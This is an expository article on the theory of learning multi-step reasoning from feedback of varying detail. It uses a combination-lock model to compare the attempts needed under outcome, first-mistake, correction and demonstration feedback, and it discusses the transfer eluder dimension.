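# How the detail of step-level feedback changes the cost of learning multi-step reasoning

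## Multi-step reasoning as search, and the kinds of feedback on it

Multi-step reasoning means solving a problem through a series of intermediate results, each of which depends on the ones before it. A large language model, a program that generates text one small fragment (a token) at a time, does this by writing out the intermediate results before it gives an answer. Researchers call the written series a chain of thought. An early error usually spoils every later step, so the process needs feedback, which can come from a teacher, a program that checks answers, a second model, or the same model rereading its own work. The feedback can range from the word "wrong" to a worked solution. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of theorists tried to calculate how much sooner a learner reaches the right solution when the feedback is more detailed.

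### Steps, chains and first mistakes

A step is one unit of a written solution that a reader can judge right or wrong given what precedes it. In school algebra a step is usually a line; in a proof it may be a sentence or a whole lemma. Steps are larger than tokens, and *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) models reasoning at the level of steps. A chain is a complete sequence of L steps from the problem to the answer. An attempt is one chain that the learner proposes before receiving feedback. A single response from a current reasoning model can contain several attempts, since these models often write out a failed solution, remark on the error and start again from an earlier line.

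All the partial chains for a problem form a tree with the problem at its root. Each branch adds one possible next step, and each path from the root to a tip is a chain. Solving the problem means finding a path that ends in a correct solution. A basic method is backtracking, which *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) describes as extending a partial solution step by step and retracting a decision when the current path fails. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) turns a 2025 theory by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua into a training method. They distinguish the ability to search for a solution from the ability to validate a proposed one, and argue that validating is often much easier. If they are right, a commentator who could not have solved the problem may still be able to tell where an attempt went wrong.

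"Where it went wrong" needs a definition, because errors breed. Suppose a learner has to solve 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 and writes:

1. 3x − 6 = 2x + 5
2. 3x = 2x − 1
3. x = −1

Line 1 is right. Line 2 is wrong because the learner subtracted 6 on the right-hand side instead of adding it. Line 3 follows from line 2 but is still not the answer, which is 11. Careful graders could disagree about whether line 3 counts as a mistake, but they would agree that the first mistake is in line 2, which is why the theory uses the first mistake. Wolf and colleagues define it as the earliest position at which the chain so far is no longer part of any correct chain.

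Four kinds of feedback on this attempt are possible, in rising order of detail:

| Kind | What the learner receives | The comment on this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | One bit: whether the whole chain is right | "Wrong." |
| First-mistake feedback | The position of the earliest wrong step, without the right step | "Line 2 is the first wrong line." |
| Correction | The position of the earliest wrong step, together with a right step for that position | "Line 2 is the first wrong line. It should be 3x = 2x + 11." |
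| Demonstration | A complete correct chain | "3x − 6 = 2x + 5; 3x = 2x + 11; x = 11." |

First-mistake feedback also confirms the lines before the mistake. If line 2 is the first wrong line, line 1 must be right. A correction to line 2 leaves the learner to work out the lines after it, which is trivial here but wouldn't be in a proof with forty steps to go. A demonstration doesn't depend on the attempt, so the learner would have received the same three lines after handing in a blank page.

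Outcome feedback in this strict sense also differs from what most automatic graders give. A grader that checks only the final answer would pass an attempt in which a second slip happened to cancel the first, such as the wrong line 2 above followed by "x = 11". *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) uses the standard terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Outcome supervision assigns a reward to the finished solution, and process supervision assigns one to every intermediate step. One advantage of process supervision, according to the paper, is that it catches attempts that go wrong in the middle but still reach the right answer.

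### The hidden chain

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses an idealised problem to find out how much each kind of feedback helps. Most of the later arguments either use this problem or react against it. One hidden chain of L steps is correct, and the right step at each position is one of k candidates. The learner proposes a complete chain, earns a reward of 1 if every step matches the hidden chain and 0 otherwise, receives one of the four kinds of feedback, and tries again.

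A combination lock has the same structure. It has L dials with k numbers on each, and it opens only when every dial is set to the right number. An ordinary lock gives outcome feedback, since the person turning the dials can observe only whether it opens. A badly made lock that clicked at the first wrong dial would give first-mistake feedback, which would make it easier to open.

Suppose each of the three lines in the algebra attempt has ten candidates, giving 1,000 possible chains. After the failed attempt, outcome feedback rules out one chain and leaves 999. First-mistake feedback settles line 1 and rules out one candidate for line 2, which leaves 9 × 10 = 90 chains. The correction also settles line 2 and leaves 10, while the demonstration settles all three lines and leaves one.

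Most of the drop from 999 to 90 comes from the certificate on line 1. If the mistake had been in line 1, first-mistake feedback would have certified nothing and left 900 chains. That would still remove a hundred chains, compared with one under outcome feedback, because ruling out a chain's opening also rules out every possible continuation of it. This difference is central to Wolf and colleagues' theory. Such differences compound over many attempts, so the number of failures grows exponentially with L under outcome feedback but stops at one under demonstration.

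In the idealised problem, each of the four kinds of feedback also includes the information in the less detailed kinds, so more detail can never hurt a learner that knows how to use it. A learner can compare a demonstration with its own attempt and find the correction at the first line where the two differ. The correction includes the position of the first mistake, which implies the verdict "wrong".

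The lock is a poor likeness of algebra in at least three respects, and each of them comes back to trouble the theory.

A real problem usually has several correct chains. After line 1, the learner could also have written x − 6 = 5. If a teacher starts by subtracting 2x from both sides of the original equation, the demonstration will differ from the attempt at line 1, even though the attempt was correct there. Comparing the two then no longer locates the mistake. Wolf and colleagues state their main theorem for a single solution and treat the general case separately.

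The dials of a lock are also independent, so someone who knows the combination could judge dial 3 while dial 2 is still wrong. Xu and colleagues give an example of this sort, in which a learner guesses a hidden string of L zeros and ones and is told after each try which digits are right. One try is enough to reveal the whole string, because a wrong digit has only one alternative. A learner told only whether the whole string is right may need on the order of 2^L tries. Lines of algebra can't be judged independently in this way, because whether "x = −1" is a good third line depends on the second.

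A language model generates its next line instead of choosing from a given list of k candidates, and it assigns some lines far higher probability than others. Wolf and colleagues therefore keep a limit on the number of possible next steps but also assume that, from any partial chain that is still correct, the model writes a correct next step with at least some fixed probability, which may be very small. Without feedback, the chance of a correct chain can still shrink exponentially with its length. A model that gets each line right nine times in ten, independently, will finish a fifty-line solution without error about once in two hundred attempts.

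### Where the four kinds sit in an older taxonomy

The names that Xu and colleagues attach to the four kinds come from a benchmark. Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues (2023), in *LLF-Bench*, built eight sets of tasks, among them poem writing, film recommendation and the control of a simulated robot arm, in which an agent has to improve from comments in ordinary language and never sees a numerical score. They sorted the comments with the help of a 2008 review of classroom feedback by the education researcher V. J. Shute, which gave them three families: how the learner is doing now, what was good or bad about past behaviour, and what to do next. Splitting the last two families into positive and negative yields five types:

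- reward, the success signal put into words;
- hindsight-positive, an explanation of a past action that was desirable;
- hindsight-negative, an explanation of a past action that was undesirable;
- future-positive, a suggestion of an action that could be good;
- future-negative, a warning about actions to avoid.

Xu and colleagues match outcome feedback to reward, first-mistake feedback to hindsight-negative, correction to hindsight-positive and demonstration to future-positive. Three of the four matches are reasonable, though a bare line number is less informative than the "explanation" described in the benchmark. The match for correction is loose. Cheng and colleagues use "hindsight-positive" for praise of something the learner did, whereas "it should be 3x = 2x + 11" concerns something the learner failed to do. It looks more like a hindsight-negative comment with a future-positive one attached.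 The table in which Xu and colleagues list the four kinds even labels correction a "suggestion", the word Cheng and colleagues use for the future types. The mismatch doesn't affect the proofs, which use only the content of each message, but it matters to anyone who wants to apply a result from one paper to the other by matching labels.

The fifth type, future-negative, has no counterpart among the four. For the algebra attempt, it might be "when you clear the −6, don't subtract".

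### Three different costs

Many papers in this area claim that some kind of feedback makes learning more efficient, often exponentially so, but they do not all measure efficiency in the same way.

For the hidden-chain problem, we can count how many complete chains the learner proposes on one fixed problem before it gets that problem right. Wolf and colleagues also use this count, which they call sampling complexity, for a model that retries a problem with its earlier failures still available to it. Solving one problem this way does not guarantee that the learner will solve the next.

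Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, count the labelled examples a learner needs. The learner receives randomly drawn problems with solutions and must find a method that works on new problems from the same source. The sample complexity is the number of examples that suffices for the method to err on at most a fraction ε of new problems, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples. They define it separately for learners given full chains and learners given only final answers, but test both on final answers alone. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) uses the same framework with a stricter test, in which the method must reproduce the entire chain without a single wrong token.

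In simulations, *CoT Information* (2025) finds that full chains cut the number of training problems needed by a factor of between 100 and 1,000. This result doesn't indicate how many tries a model will need on a given problem.

Jia and colleagues also count labelled data, here recorded attempts by an earlier policy (a rule for choosing the next step). In their main result, the learner makes no new attempts and must learn a good policy from the recordings.

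The remaining cost is regret, which Xu and colleagues define as the difference between the best possible reward and the learner's expected reward, summed over T attempts. In the hidden-chain problem this is nearly the same as counting attempts, because every wrong chain loses exactly 1. A learner that fails forty times and then always repeats the right chain has a regret of forty. The two measures can differ when rewards can take values between 0 and 1. A learner that settles early on a nearly perfect answer may have little regret over many attempts without ever finding the best answer. Xu and colleagues' general guarantees concern regret, while their figures for the hidden chain can be converted into numbers of attempts.

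Confusing these makes compatible results look contradictory. Jia and colleagues prove that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps, provided that the recorded attempts cover the states and steps a good policy would visit. Xu and colleagues find an exponential gap between outcome feedback and first-mistake feedback. These results can both be true because the first assumes recorded attempts that already contain the useful steps, while the second concerns a learner that starts without recordings and has to find those steps by chance.

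Feedback can also include the position of the mistake, the right step at that position, or the rest of the solution. For a lock, we can calculate exactly how much each of these is worth. For a language model, their value also depends on whether anyone can find the first mistake reliably and whether the model uses the information sensibly. Researchers increasingly find the first mistake with process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps. The effort needed to produce each kind of feedback matters too. A program can often check a final answer with almost no effort, while step-by-step labels have so far taken substantial human effort, and a demonstration requires somebody who can already solve the problem.

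## How many attempts each kind of feedback costs

The example here is a lock with five dials of ten digits each, where the digits stand for the candidate steps at each position. So L = 5, k = 10, and one of the 10^5 = 100,000 possible chains is right. The feedback never contains an error. Feedback that sometimes points at the wrong step changes the counts a good deal, and a later section covers it. The worst-case figures below hold whichever chain is right, while the averages assume that every chain is equally likely. Both include the final successful attempt, so the number of failures is one lower.

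### Outcome feedback

A learner with outcome feedback learns from a failed attempt only that the chain it tried is wrong. If it never repeats a chain, it needs at most 100,000 attempts and 50,000.5 on average. No other order lowers the average, because all the untried chains stay equally likely until one opens the lock. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, surveys problems in which an algorithm can learn only by submitting candidate solutions and reading their scores. She lists this one as Needle and credits Droste, Jansen and Wegener with proving that (N + 1)/2 attempts is the best possible average for N candidates.

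Even this average requires the learner to keep a record of the chains it has tried. A learner that keeps no record and draws a random chain each time needs 100,000 attempts on average, and there is no limit to how many it might need.

### First-mistake feedback

If the first mistake is at position l, no correct chain can begin with the attempt's first l steps. This rules out k^(L−l) chains, which is 10,000 chains if the mistake is at position 1 and only the attempt itself if it is at position 5. The confirmed steps before the mistake rule out further chains.

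In a short example run, the hidden chain is 2-0-1-0-3, and the learner always proposes the lowest number that fits all the feedback so far.

| Attempt | Chain | First mistake | Chains still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0-0-0-0-0 | position 1 | 90,000 |
| 2 | 1-0-0-0-0 | position 1 | 80,000 |
| 3 | 2-0-0-0-0 | position 3 | 900 |
| 4 | 2-0-1-0-0 | position 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 2-0-1-0-1 | position 5 | 8 |
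| 6 | 2-0-1-0-2 | position 5 | 7 |
| 7 | 2-0-1-0-3 | none | 1 |

The zeros at positions 2 and 4 were already right, so those positions caused no failures. The other three led to two, one and three failures. Under this rule, the number of failures is the sum of the digits in the hidden chain. The worst chain is 9-9-9-9-9, with 45 failures before success on attempt 46. The average digit is 4.5, so a chain takes 23.5 attempts on average, of which 22.5 are failures.

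The ceiling of 45 holds for any learner whose guesses fit all past feedback, not just one that counts upwards from zero. A guess fits if it could still be the hidden chain. Each failure reveals a failed opening, made of l − 1 right steps followed by one wrong step. The right steps are fixed and the wrong one can be any of k − 1 candidates, so there are k − 1 failed openings for each value of l and L(k − 1) altogether. A chain that fits the past feedback can't begin with an opening that has already failed, so each failure uses up a new one. After L(k − 1) failures there are none left, and the next attempt must succeed. The learner always has a chain to propose, because the hidden chain itself fits the feedback.

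This proof relies only on ruling out failed openings. In the three-line algebra example of the previous section, most of the drop in the number of possible chains came from knowing that the earlier lines were right, but that knowledge doesn't lower the maximum number of failures here. A learner that ignored it might abandon a correct opening and waste some attempts, but it would still fail at most 45 times. If it tried the chains in numerical order, skipping those with failed openings, it would be doing ordinary backtracking and would never abandon a correct opening. For example, after 2-0-0-0-0 fails at position 3, the next chain without a failed opening is 2-0-1-0-0, which is also what the better-informed learner proposed.

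The proof also holds when the candidates at position 3 depend on what the learner wrote at position 2, as they can in algebra but not in a lock with independent dials. Failed openings branch off from the correct chain, so only the candidates that follow a correct opening matter, and each correct opening can have its own list of k. The bound therefore applies to a tree of partial solutions too, as long as only one chain is correct.

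Memory matters more here than it did for outcome feedback. A learner that remembers which steps are confirmed but forgets which candidates have failed has a one-in-ten chance of guessing right on each attempt, so it averages nine failures per position instead of 4.5. Its average total doubles to 45 failures, and the number of possible failures no longer has an upper limit.

Xu and colleagues give a slightly looser figure of kL + 1, or 51 in this example, with the same order of growth. They bound the transfer eluder dimension, a general measure explained in the next section, and their proof allows k wrong steps at each position, although only k − 1 exist.

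### Why no learner can guarantee fewer than 46

A learner can also try chains it has already ruled out. Players of Mastermind, the board game in which one player deduces another's secret colour code, sometimes make a guess they know is wrong because the reply will be useful. Perhaps a learner with first-mistake feedback could do the same and need fewer than 46 attempts.

It can't, and the usual way to show this is to imagine an adversarial lockmaker who answers the learner's attempts without having chosen a combination. His answers only have to be consistent with some combination at the end. He works on one position at a time, starting with the first.

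The lockmaker compares each attempt with the steps he has already fixed. If they differ, he reports the first position where they differ, which the learner could have predicted. If they match, he looks at the learner's step at the current position. As long as another candidate for that position is still open, he calls the learner's step the first mistake and crosses it off his list. Once he has crossed off nine candidates, he fixes the tenth as the correct step and moves to the next position. If an attempt contains the tenth candidate, he judges its next step in the same way.

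Each answer rules out at most one candidate. With nine wrong candidates at each of five positions, the person giving feedback can reject 45 attempts before having to accept one. So for any method the learner uses, there is a chain on which it fails 45 times. Deliberately guessing a step wrong only adds attempts, because the feedback reveals nothing about the steps after the first error.

A learner can avoid having one chain that always goes badly by shuffling the candidates at random before it starts. It then averages 23.5 attempts on every chain, including 9-9-9-9-9, although an unlucky shuffle can still take 46. The average can't be improved either. For k = 2 the formula L(k − 1)/2 + 1 gives L/2 + 1, and Doerr reports that Droste, Jansen and Wegener proved L/2 to be optimal up to lower-order terms. The crucial fact, she explains, is that an algorithm has no information about a position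 until it has submitted an attempt with every earlier position right.

### Corrections and demonstrations

With corrections, every failure settles at least one new position, so there are at most five failures and six attempts. The lockmaker can force all five failures by rejecting the learner's step at the first unsettled position each time and naming a different one. On average, the learner's own guess at a new position is right one time in ten, so it has 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 failures and needs 5.5 attempts.

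Under correction, the number of candidates per position barely affects the average number of failures. Going from ten candidates to a thousand would raise that average only from 4.5 to 4.995.

A learner that sees a demonstration after its first failure succeeds on its second attempt. The average is slightly below two attempts only because the learner has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right on its first.

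| Kind of feedback | Attempts at worst | On average | Worst case, k = 10 and L = 5 | Average, k = 10 and L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | k^L | (k^L + 1)/2 | 100,000 | 50,000.5 |
| First mistake | L(k − 1) + 1 | L(k − 1)/2 + 1 | 46 | 23.5 |
| Correction | L + 1 | L(1 − 1/k) + 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Demonstration | 2 | 2 − k^(−L) | 2 | 1.99999 |

If the chain grows from five steps to ten, the maximum number of attempts rises from 100,000 to ten billion under outcome feedback, from 46 to 91 under first-mistake feedback, and from 6 to 11 under correction. If the chain instead stays at five steps but each step has a hundred candidates, the maximum is again ten billion under outcome feedback, 496 under first-mistake feedback, and still 6 under correction. By far the largest reduction comes from identifying where the first mistake is, rather than only whether the outcome is right.

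### Counting the bits

The size of these gaps is less surprising if we measure how much information, in bits, the learner gets from each reply. A reply that reduces the number of possible chains from A to B gives log₂(A/B) bits, so one that halves the possibilities gives one bit. Finding one chain among 100,000 takes log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits in total.

Under outcome feedback, a failed first attempt rules out one of 100,000 possibilities, which provides 0.000014 bits of information. A successful one provides the full 16.6 bits but happens only once in 100,000 times, so it adds 0.00017 bits to the average. The first attempt therefore provides about 0.0002 bits on average, nearly all of it from the small chance of success.

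For first-mistake feedback and corrections, the value of the reply depends on how far the learner got before going wrong.

| First mistake at | Probability | Chains left: location only | Bits | Chains left: correction | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| position 1 | 0.9 | 90,000 | 0.15 | 10,000 | 3.32 |
| position 2 | 0.09 | 9,000 | 3.47 | 1,000 | 6.64 |
| position 3 | 0.009 | 900 | 6.80 | 100 | 9.97 |
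| position 4 | 0.0009 | 90 | 10.12 | 10 | 13.29 |
| position 5 | 0.00009 | 9 | 13.44 | 1 | 16.61 |
| none (success) | 0.00001 | 1 | 16.61 | 1 | 16.61 |

On average, the first attempt yields 0.0002 bits under a verdict, 0.52 bits under first-mistake feedback and 3.7 bits under correction. A demonstration yields all 16.6 bits whatever the learner wrote. The largest proportional increase is again from the verdict to the location of the first mistake, by a factor of almost 3,000.

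The 0.52 bits are still rather low for a reply that can take six values. If all six were equally likely, the reply would carry 2.6 bits. It carries less because nine times in ten it is "position 1", which rules out only one digit out of ten. Replies carry more information as the untried digits at a position run out. Over a whole run of 23.5 attempts, the learner has to collect 16.6 bits, or about 0.7 per attempt.

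Counting possible replies therefore gives a lower bound that can be very weak. Doerr shows that if each reply can take at most m values, any algorithm needs on average at least ⌈log_m(N)⌉ − 1 attempts to find one optimum among N candidates. For our lock, this gives 16 attempts under outcome feedback, where the actual average is about 50,000, and six under first-mistake feedback, where it is 23.5. She notes that the bound works best when all replies are equally likely, and that this is not typical.

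### Labels on every step

Feedback that stops at the first wrong step reveals nothing about the steps after it, so an obvious improvement is for the commentator to label every step right or wrong. If the steps can be judged independently, like the dials of a lock, the learner can search all five positions at once. It proposes 0-0-0-0-0, keeps the digits that are right, replaces every other digit with a 1, and so on. After nine failed attempts, it has ruled out nine digits at every unsettled position, so the tenth attempt is always right. The average is about 8.8 attempts. The first attempt yields 2.3 bits of information, five times what a single dial would yield.

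With a label on every step, the worst case no longer depends on the length of the chain, so whether labels or corrections take fewer attempts depends on how long the chain is. On our five-step lock, corrections are better, with at most six attempts against ten. On a fifty-step lock with ten digits per dial, a learner with labels on every step would still need at most ten attempts, while one that receives corrections could need 51 and one that is told only about the first mistake could need 451. With two candidates per position, a single attempt reveals the whole chain, as in the string-guessing example from Xu and colleagues. Doerr gives the average for this case as 2 − 2^(−L) attempts, where L is the length of the chain.

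When steps are independent, the learner may not even need to know where its mistakes are. Suppose each position has two candidates and the learner is told only how many of its steps are right. Erdős and Rényi studied this problem in the 1960s as a coin-weighing puzzle. According to Doerr, the best method needs between L/log₂L and 2L/log₂L attempts for a long chain of L steps. For a thousand steps, that would be about 100 to 200 attempts if the formula is already accurate at that length, while first-mistake feedback would take about 500 on average. A count of right steps gives information about the end of the chain even when the beginning is wrong.

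This is rarely possible in reasoning, because later steps build on the error. Graders could disagree about whether the last line of the earlier algebra attempt, x = −1, is right, and neither label would help the learner much. If they mark it right because it follows from line 2, a learner that treats it as settled will never reach x = 11. Marking it wrong teaches the learner almost nothing, because after fixing line 2 it has no reason to write x = −1 anyway.

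In a tree of partial solutions, every step after the first mistake lies on a branch that the first mistake has already ruled out, so a label on such a step gives no information about the candidates that follow the correct opening. The learner then gains no more than it would from first-mistake feedback and still needs up to 46 attempts. Labels are independent when the parts of a task are separate, as in a worksheet of five unrelated sums or a program whose functions each have their own test. Such tasks are hardly multi-step reasoning in the sense used here, though a long proof that rests on several separate lemmas may come close.

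### When the learner doesn't know which step is meant

So far, the learner has known which of its steps each comment referred to, but comments on real work can be less clear. A teacher might say of an essay, "your first three points are fine, but the fourth is wrong," counting the points in an order the student would not have chosen.

LeadingOnes is a standard test problem for evolutionary algorithms, which search by randomly changing candidate solutions and keeping the better ones. Each candidate is a string of L zeros and ones, and its score is the number of correct positions before the first wrong one, so this is first-mistake feedback with k = 2. In the harder version, the scoring checks the positions in a secret order. A score of 3 then means that the first three positions in that order are correct, but the learner isn't told which three they are. The learner has to discover both the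 string and enough of the order to use the scores.

*The query complexity of finding a hidden permutation* (Afshani, Agrawal and colleagues, 2013) establishes how many attempts this takes, and the same researchers published a full version as *The Query Complexity of a Permutation-Based Variant of Mastermind* (2018). A learner that makes no random choices needs a number of attempts proportional to L log L. Random choices reduce this to order L log log L, and no method can achieve a lower order.

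The L log L method is a binary search. The learner starts from all zeros or all ones, whichever scores 0 (one of them must). It then flips half of the positions. If the score rises, the position checked first is in the flipped half. Otherwise, it is in the other half. The learner keeps halving the remaining set until one position is left, which takes ten halvings for a string of 1,024 positions. It then fixes that position and searches for the next one.

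Afshani and colleagues use an opponent much like the lockmaker to prove that a learner that makes no random choices can't do substantially better. The opponent always gives the answer that leaves at least half of the candidates for the position in question. The learner therefore needs on the order of log L attempts for every two positions it identifies.

The randomised method works on many positions of the secret order in parallel. For each position, the learner keeps a set of candidate places, and in each attempt it flips a small random sample from every set. If the score stays up, no sample contained the correct place for its position, so the learner can shrink all the sets at once. If the score drops, its new value identifies the earliest position whose sample contained the correct place. A typical attempt yields on the order of log L/log log L bits, whereas a step of binary search usually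 yields a constant number.

Not knowing what the comment refers to thus multiplies the number of attempts needed by a logarithm, or by the logarithm of a logarithm. This increase is small compared with the exponential difference between getting a location and getting only a verdict, so even a vague location greatly helps a learner that searches carefully.

Simpler learners need many more attempts. Most standard evolutionary algorithms need on the order of L² attempts on LeadingOnes, according to Afshani and colleagues. This is at least partly because their memory is limited. *The (1+1) Elitist Black-Box Complexity of LeadingOnes* (2016) proves that a learner needs on the order of L² attempts if it keeps only its best attempt so far and no information from worse ones.

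Versions with more than two candidates per position are closer to our lock. Ben Jedidia, Doerr and Krejca (2023), in *Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms for Multi-Valued Decision Variables*, analysed a method that stores a probability for each of the k candidates at each position. It draws a batch of attempts from these probabilities, selects the highest-scoring ones, and resets each candidate's probability to its frequency at that position among the selected attempts. With well-chosen settings, the method needs at most on the order of k(ln k)²L² ln L attempts, and they prove a lower bound that is smaller only by a factor of ln k. The number of attempts is therefore at least on the order of L ln L ln k times the L(k − 1) failures of a learner that crosses out openings.

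Some of these attempts are needed because the scores carry no information about later positions while the early ones are unsettled. During that time, the probabilities at later positions drift at random, and the method may come to favour a wrong candidate at position 40 before it has any evidence about that position. Ben Jedidia and colleagues show that this drift becomes a problem k times sooner with k candidates than with two, so the method has to change its probabilities by smaller amounts. Adak and Witt (2025), in *A Runtime Analysis of the Multi-Valued Compact Genetic Algorithm on Generalized LeadingOnes*, studied a related method that compares only two attempts at a time. They obtained an upper bound on the number of attempts of order L²k² log³L log²k, which holds with high probability, though the true number may be lower.

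### What each kind of feedback is worth

More detailed feedback usually costs more. If the price were always the same, everyone would ask for demonstrations, the most detailed kind. The average number of attempts needed with each kind of feedback shows how much more a buyer should be willing to pay for extra detail.

With locations alone, the learner fails L(k − 1)/2 times on average and needs a location after each failure. With corrections, it fails L(1 − 1/k) times on average and needs a correction after each failure. The first number is k/2 times the second, so a correction is worth buying if it costs less than k/2 locations, or five in our example. A demonstration replaces all the corrections, so it is worth buying if it costs less than L(1 − 1/k) corrections, or 4.5 in our example. A buyer who cares only about the worst case should use higher thresholds: k − 1 = 9 locations for a correction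 and L = 5 corrections for a demonstration.

Suppose a location costs £1, a correction £4 and a demonstration £20. The average total is then £22.50 for locations, £18 for corrections and £20 for a demonstration, so corrections are cheapest. If each failed attempt also costs £1 to produce, the totals rise to £45, £22.50 and £21, and the demonstration becomes cheapest. Higher attempt costs always favour more detailed feedback, because each avoided failure saves more money.

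The comparison between corrections and demonstrations changes if we count the lines the teacher writes. A demonstration takes five lines, slightly more than the 4.5 lines of correction the learner needs on average, since the learner sometimes guesses a step without help. But the teacher has to read the attempt and find the mistake before writing a correction, which isn't necessary for a demonstration.

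A buyer can also mix the kinds of feedback, but a correction saves fewer failures the later it comes. After the first failure at a position, nine candidates are left, so a correction saves the four further failures the learner would average there if it received only locations. After five failures, a correction would save only two on average. After nine, it saves none, because the learner already knows the answer. It therefore makes sense to buy a correction at the first failure on a position or not at all.

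Locations and bare verdicts can be compared in the same way. On the five-step lock, a learner fails nearly 50,000 times on average with verdicts alone and 22.5 times with locations, so one location replaces about 2,200 verdicts. On a two-step lock with the same ten digits per dial, the averages are 49.5 and nine, so one location replaces only 5.5 verdicts. For short problems, a program that checks answers at almost no cost may well be the better choice, provided that attempts are cheap too.

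## A general measure of what feedback reveals

The counts in the previous section depend on the lock having dials, but comments in ordinary language often don't refer to anything like a dial. A reader who says a summary is accurate but overlooks the main character's motives narrows down what a good summary would be, without identifying a failed opening to cross off. Xu and colleagues therefore define a measure of difficulty for any feedback that a learner can check against its ideas about the problem. For the lock, this measure should give the same counts as before, and it does after one correction to the definition.

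### Hypotheses and the verifier

Xu and colleagues call their framework learning from language feedback. The learner repeatedly picks an action a from a finite set. For a reasoning problem, an action is a complete attempt. Each action earns a reward r\*(a) between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. The learner receives only a comment o, whose probability depends on the action.

A learner can improve only if the comments are related to the rewards, and a hypothesis specifies how they are related. A hypothesis η is a text that describes the problem in enough detail to determine both the reward r_η(a) of every action and the distribution f_η(a) of comments on that action. For a film recommender, it could be a description of the user's tastes. For the lock, it is a combination plus the rule for commenting on wrong ones. The true hypothesis, η\*, belongs to a known but possibly enormous set.

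The learner must be able to work out how good each action would be if a hypothesis η were true. It must also be able to check comments against η, using a verifier, a function ℓ(a, o, η) that scores from 0 to 1 how badly η fits the comment o on the action a. A score of 0 means that there is no conflict. The learner doesn't have to predict the comments, which would be unrealistic for ordinary language.

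As with a unit test in programming, passing the verifier doesn't prove a hypothesis true. Xu and colleagues give the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the learner calls heads and hears "match", that rules out 0 but fits both 0.1 and 0.5. If the feedback added that the coin seems to favour tails, a good verifier would count that against 0.5 as well.

The comments and the verifier can both be noisy, as long as no other hypothesis has a lower expected loss than the true one on any action. Xu and colleagues call this unbiased feedback. Formally, if η is true and the comment O comes from f_η(a), then η minimises E[ℓ(a, O, η′)] over all η′ for every action a.

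### The transfer eluder dimension

Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013 for learners that do see their rewards. It measures how long a learner can keep choosing actions whose rewards it couldn't have inferred from earlier ones. An action a is ε-dependent on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if any two candidate reward functions r and r′ that nearly agree on the earlier actions also nearly agree on a:

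Σᵢ (r(aᵢ) − r′(aᵢ))² ≤ ε² implies |r(a) − r′(a)| ≤ ε.

Otherwise a is ε-independent of them. The eluder dimension at tolerance ε is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every action is ε′-independent of the actions before it.

On the five-dial lock, each candidate reward function gives 1 to a single chain and 0 to the rest. If every chain tried so far has failed and at least two remain, any of those remaining could be the right one, so the learner can't deduce the reward of the next chain. Only the reward of the last of the 100,000 chains can be deduced by elimination. The eluder dimension is therefore 99,999, which is also the largest possible number of failures under outcome feedback.

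For the transfer eluder dimension, Xu and colleagues keep the right-hand side of the condition and replace the left-hand side with losses from the verifier. An action a is now ε-dependent on the earlier ones if, for any two hypotheses η and η′,

Σᵢ (E[ℓ(aᵢ, O, η)] − ℓᵐⁱⁿ(aᵢ)) ≤ ε² implies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε,

where the comments O come from η′. To apply the condition, imagine that η′ is true, generate comments on the earlier actions, and see how badly η fits them. The term ℓᵐⁱⁿ is the lowest expected loss that any hypothesis can achieve on those comments, and subtracting it removes the noise that no hypothesis could explain. The dimension is again the length of the longest sequence of independent actions. A short one means that comments on a few attempts settle the rewards of all the others.

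For the hidden chain, Xu and colleagues obtain these orders with ε below 1/(2L):

| Kind of feedback | Transfer eluder dimension | Most failures on the lock (k = 10, L = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | O(k^L) | 99,999 |
| First mistake | O(kL) | 45 |
| Correction | O(L) | 5 |
| Demonstration | O(1) | 1 |

### Why the dimension falls

Under outcome feedback, the comment is the reward, so the transfer eluder dimension reduces to the ordinary eluder dimension, which can't exceed the number of chains.

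With first-mistake feedback, the verifier compares the reported position l with f_η(a), where the first mistake would be if η were true. The loss is (l − f_η(a))²/L². Suppose the total loss of η on the earlier attempts is at most ε², with ε below 1/(2L). Then the two positions differ by at most Lε on each of these attempts. Since this is less than 1/2 and positions are whole numbers, η must agree exactly with every report so far.

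The wrong chains fall into L groups according to the position of their actual first mistake. If two chains in group l have the same step at position l, the report on the earlier one shows that this step is wrong after the correct opening. Every hypothesis consistent with that report, including the true one, gives the later chain a reward of 0, so the later chain's reward was already determined. An independent sequence can therefore include at most one chain per candidate step from each group. This allows at most kL wrong chains, and adding the correct chain gives a bound of kL + 1.

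For a correction with position l and right step s, the verifier computes the loss of a hypothesis η by counting the positions before l at which η's chain differs from the attempt, adding one if η's step at l differs from s, and dividing by L. A hypothesis with zero loss matches the true chain in its first l steps. The next attempt whose reward is still uncertain must also have those l steps right, so any mistake in it comes later. The reported positions therefore keep increasing, and there can be at most L of them. One wrong step produces a loss of 1/L, so this argument requires ε² < 1/L. Xu and colleagues state it for any ε below 1, which is too broad, but their limit of 1/(2L) for the table is small enough.

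For a demonstration, the loss is 1 if η's chain differs from the demonstrated chain and 0 otherwise. One demonstration leaves only the true chain, so the dimension is 1.

### A repair to the definition

The arguments for first-mistake feedback and corrections assume that one of the two hypotheses is true. The definition lets both vary, which makes the dimension far larger than the table allows. For the lock, a list can contain 10,000 chains, one for each setting of the first four dials. Each has a twin outside the list that differs from it only on the fifth dial. Every other chain in the list first differs from both twins at the same early dial, so its first mistake and correction are the same whichever twin is the combination. But the listed twin earns 1 if it is the combination and 0 if the other twin is. Under the definition, its reward therefore remains undetermined however many of the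 others the learner has tried, and the dimension is at least k^(L−1) = 10,000 for both first-mistake feedback and corrections.

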